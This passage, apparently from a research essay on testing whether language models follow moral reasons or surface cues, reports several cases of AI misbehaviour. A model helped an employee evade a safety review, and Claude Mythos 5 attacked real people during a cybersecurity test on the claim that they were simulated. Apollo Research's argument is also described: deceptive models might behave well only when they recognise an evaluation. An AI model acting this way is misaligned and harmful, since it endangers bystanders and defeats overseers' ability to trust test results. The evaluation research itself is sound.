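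Poorer results on new items than on published ones are a sign of familiarity, though the new items may simply be harder, as in the comparison by Kilov and colleagues. Small edits that reverse the right answer give a clearer test. If a well-known kidney dilemma gives one patient 20 years and the other 10, the evaluator can swap the figures and leave everything else alone. Let $m$ be the share of items that a model answers from memory, and $a$ its accuracy on the rest. If memory supplies the right answer to the originals and the wrong answer to the edited versions, then

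$$\text{accuracy on originals} = m + (1-m)a, \qquad \text{accuracy on edited versions} = (1-m)a$$

A model that scores 92% on the original items and 71% on the edited versions answers 21% of the items from memory. Its accuracy on the rest is 0.71/0.79, or 90%. The arithmetic is the same as in process dissociation, with memory in place of concern for the outcome. It also has the same weakness of assuming an order, in this case that the model always uses memory when it is available.

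Randomly generated kidney patients avoid most of this problem, because nobody has published answers for those pairs. But a model may have read that ethicists favour life-years, and may apply this principle only when a question looks like an ethics problem. Placing the same patients in an ordinary story or a work task would help detect this.

Irrelevant changes are easier to make than relevant ones, but they provide weaker evidence. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 cases with three kinds of morally irrelevant change. After these changes, the models often listed a different number of relevant features, but the content of the lists stayed similar. According to the paper, such tests are better at detecting failure than at certifying success. A model that always picks the younger patient would pass a test that changes only the weather,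 so the evaluator has to change the life-years too.

Most published tests of moral competence don't look for reasons in this way. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025. All but one tested models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference such as crowd workers' judgements. Only 28 checked whether models were consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions. Sixty-six used fixed datasets, which later models may have seen in training. Almost all the scenarios highlighted the morally relevant features in advance.

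Snoswell and colleagues object to matching verdicts for another reason: reasonable people disagree about many moral problems, so there is often no correct answer to match. They would rather check whether a model's verdicts are within a reasonable range, adequately justified and consistent. Their objection is strong when an adviser is judged against the majority's answer, but weaker when the model's job is to predict people's answers, because the evaluator can compare the model's probabilities with the full split of those answers.

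### Stated reasons

Asking a model to explain its choice can mislead, because the explanation may not reflect what determined the choice. Of the 69 papers in the survey, 33 asked for justifications, but none tested whether the justifications had determined the verdicts. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging each step of a model's argument, since imitated reasoning should fail under questioning. This could expose a bad argument, but a fluent model might defend a good argument that had nothing to do with its choice.

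A model's stated reason for a choice can be used to predict its other choices. If the stated reason for choosing Ruth is that she would gain more years, the model should choose her rival when the rival would gain more. If it still chooses Ruth in that case and switches only when her age changes, the explanation was wrong.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check with a system called CHIVE. The system collects 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a second model looks for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation of the behaviour.

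Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function added its second input to a random number below its first, but the programmer had named these inputs "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30. Gemma had relied on the names, a surface cue, instead of working through the arithmetic. In another case, a model helped an employee evade a safety review, and an agent traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

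The researchers treat the measured effects of the edits as facts, but not the explanations based on them, which may leave out other causes. They count an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the rate moves by 15 or less. They exclude edits in between from their evaluation. An evaluator who cares about smaller effects needs more than 30 responses per version. With only 30, chance alone will produce a gap of more than 15 points in roughly a quarter of comparisons when a behaviour occurs about half the time.

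Training on these experiments made models better at predicting how an edit would change their own behaviour, including on prompts from a new source. But training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results, so an evaluator still needs to run the edits.

Stated reasons can be wrong even when the stakes are high. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of a failure even if the model reasons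 that nothing is real.

### Can behaviour show that a model learned the reason?

On a practical view, a model that passes enough varied conflict tests has learned the reason in every sense that matters, because these tests directly measure whether it follows the reason or a cue. People judge each other in much the same way. A hospital trusts a doctor to allocate kidneys after seeing the doctor's decisions and hearing the explanations, without examining the doctor's brain.

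The number of conflict pairs a test needs depends on the claim. If a model makes no errors on $n$ independent pairs, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about $3/n$, so even after 300 correct answers the error rate could be as high as 1%. This limit applies only to the kind of pairs the evaluator sampled. The model could still err more often when a cue that nobody thought to vary changes, or when it does not suspect a test.

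The opposing view is that these gaps call for evidence from inside the model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, argues that a system that can deceive and recognise evaluations could appear harmless during them and behave differently in use. The system's reasoning might never mention the test, so Apollo argues that outside evaluators need access to the model's internals. Haas and colleagues also want more than good answers, because they consider competence the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. But they still propose behavioural tests, so the dispute is partly about how hard those tests have to be.

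With current tools, internal evidence is not yet an easy substitute for behavioural evidence. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of three tools that read the model's internal activity than with the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. For one tool, the outputs stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

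This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to read a model's reasons directly, but it does not rule out other uses of internal access. The same kinds of tools have helped uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. The experiment also excluded methods that alter a model's internal activity, because using them is close to running the edit itself.

Varied conflict pairs are likely to be more informative than current internal tools for testing a reward model, which has no obvious benefit from behaving differently in tests. There is a stronger case for using internal tools on a chat model that recognises evaluations. An evaluator might suppress the internal signal associated with being tested and then repeat the kidney pairs. If youth then counted for more in the model's choices, the earlier results would have understated the model's reliance on it. If nothing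 changed, the model might be consistent, or the evaluator might have suppressed the wrong signal.
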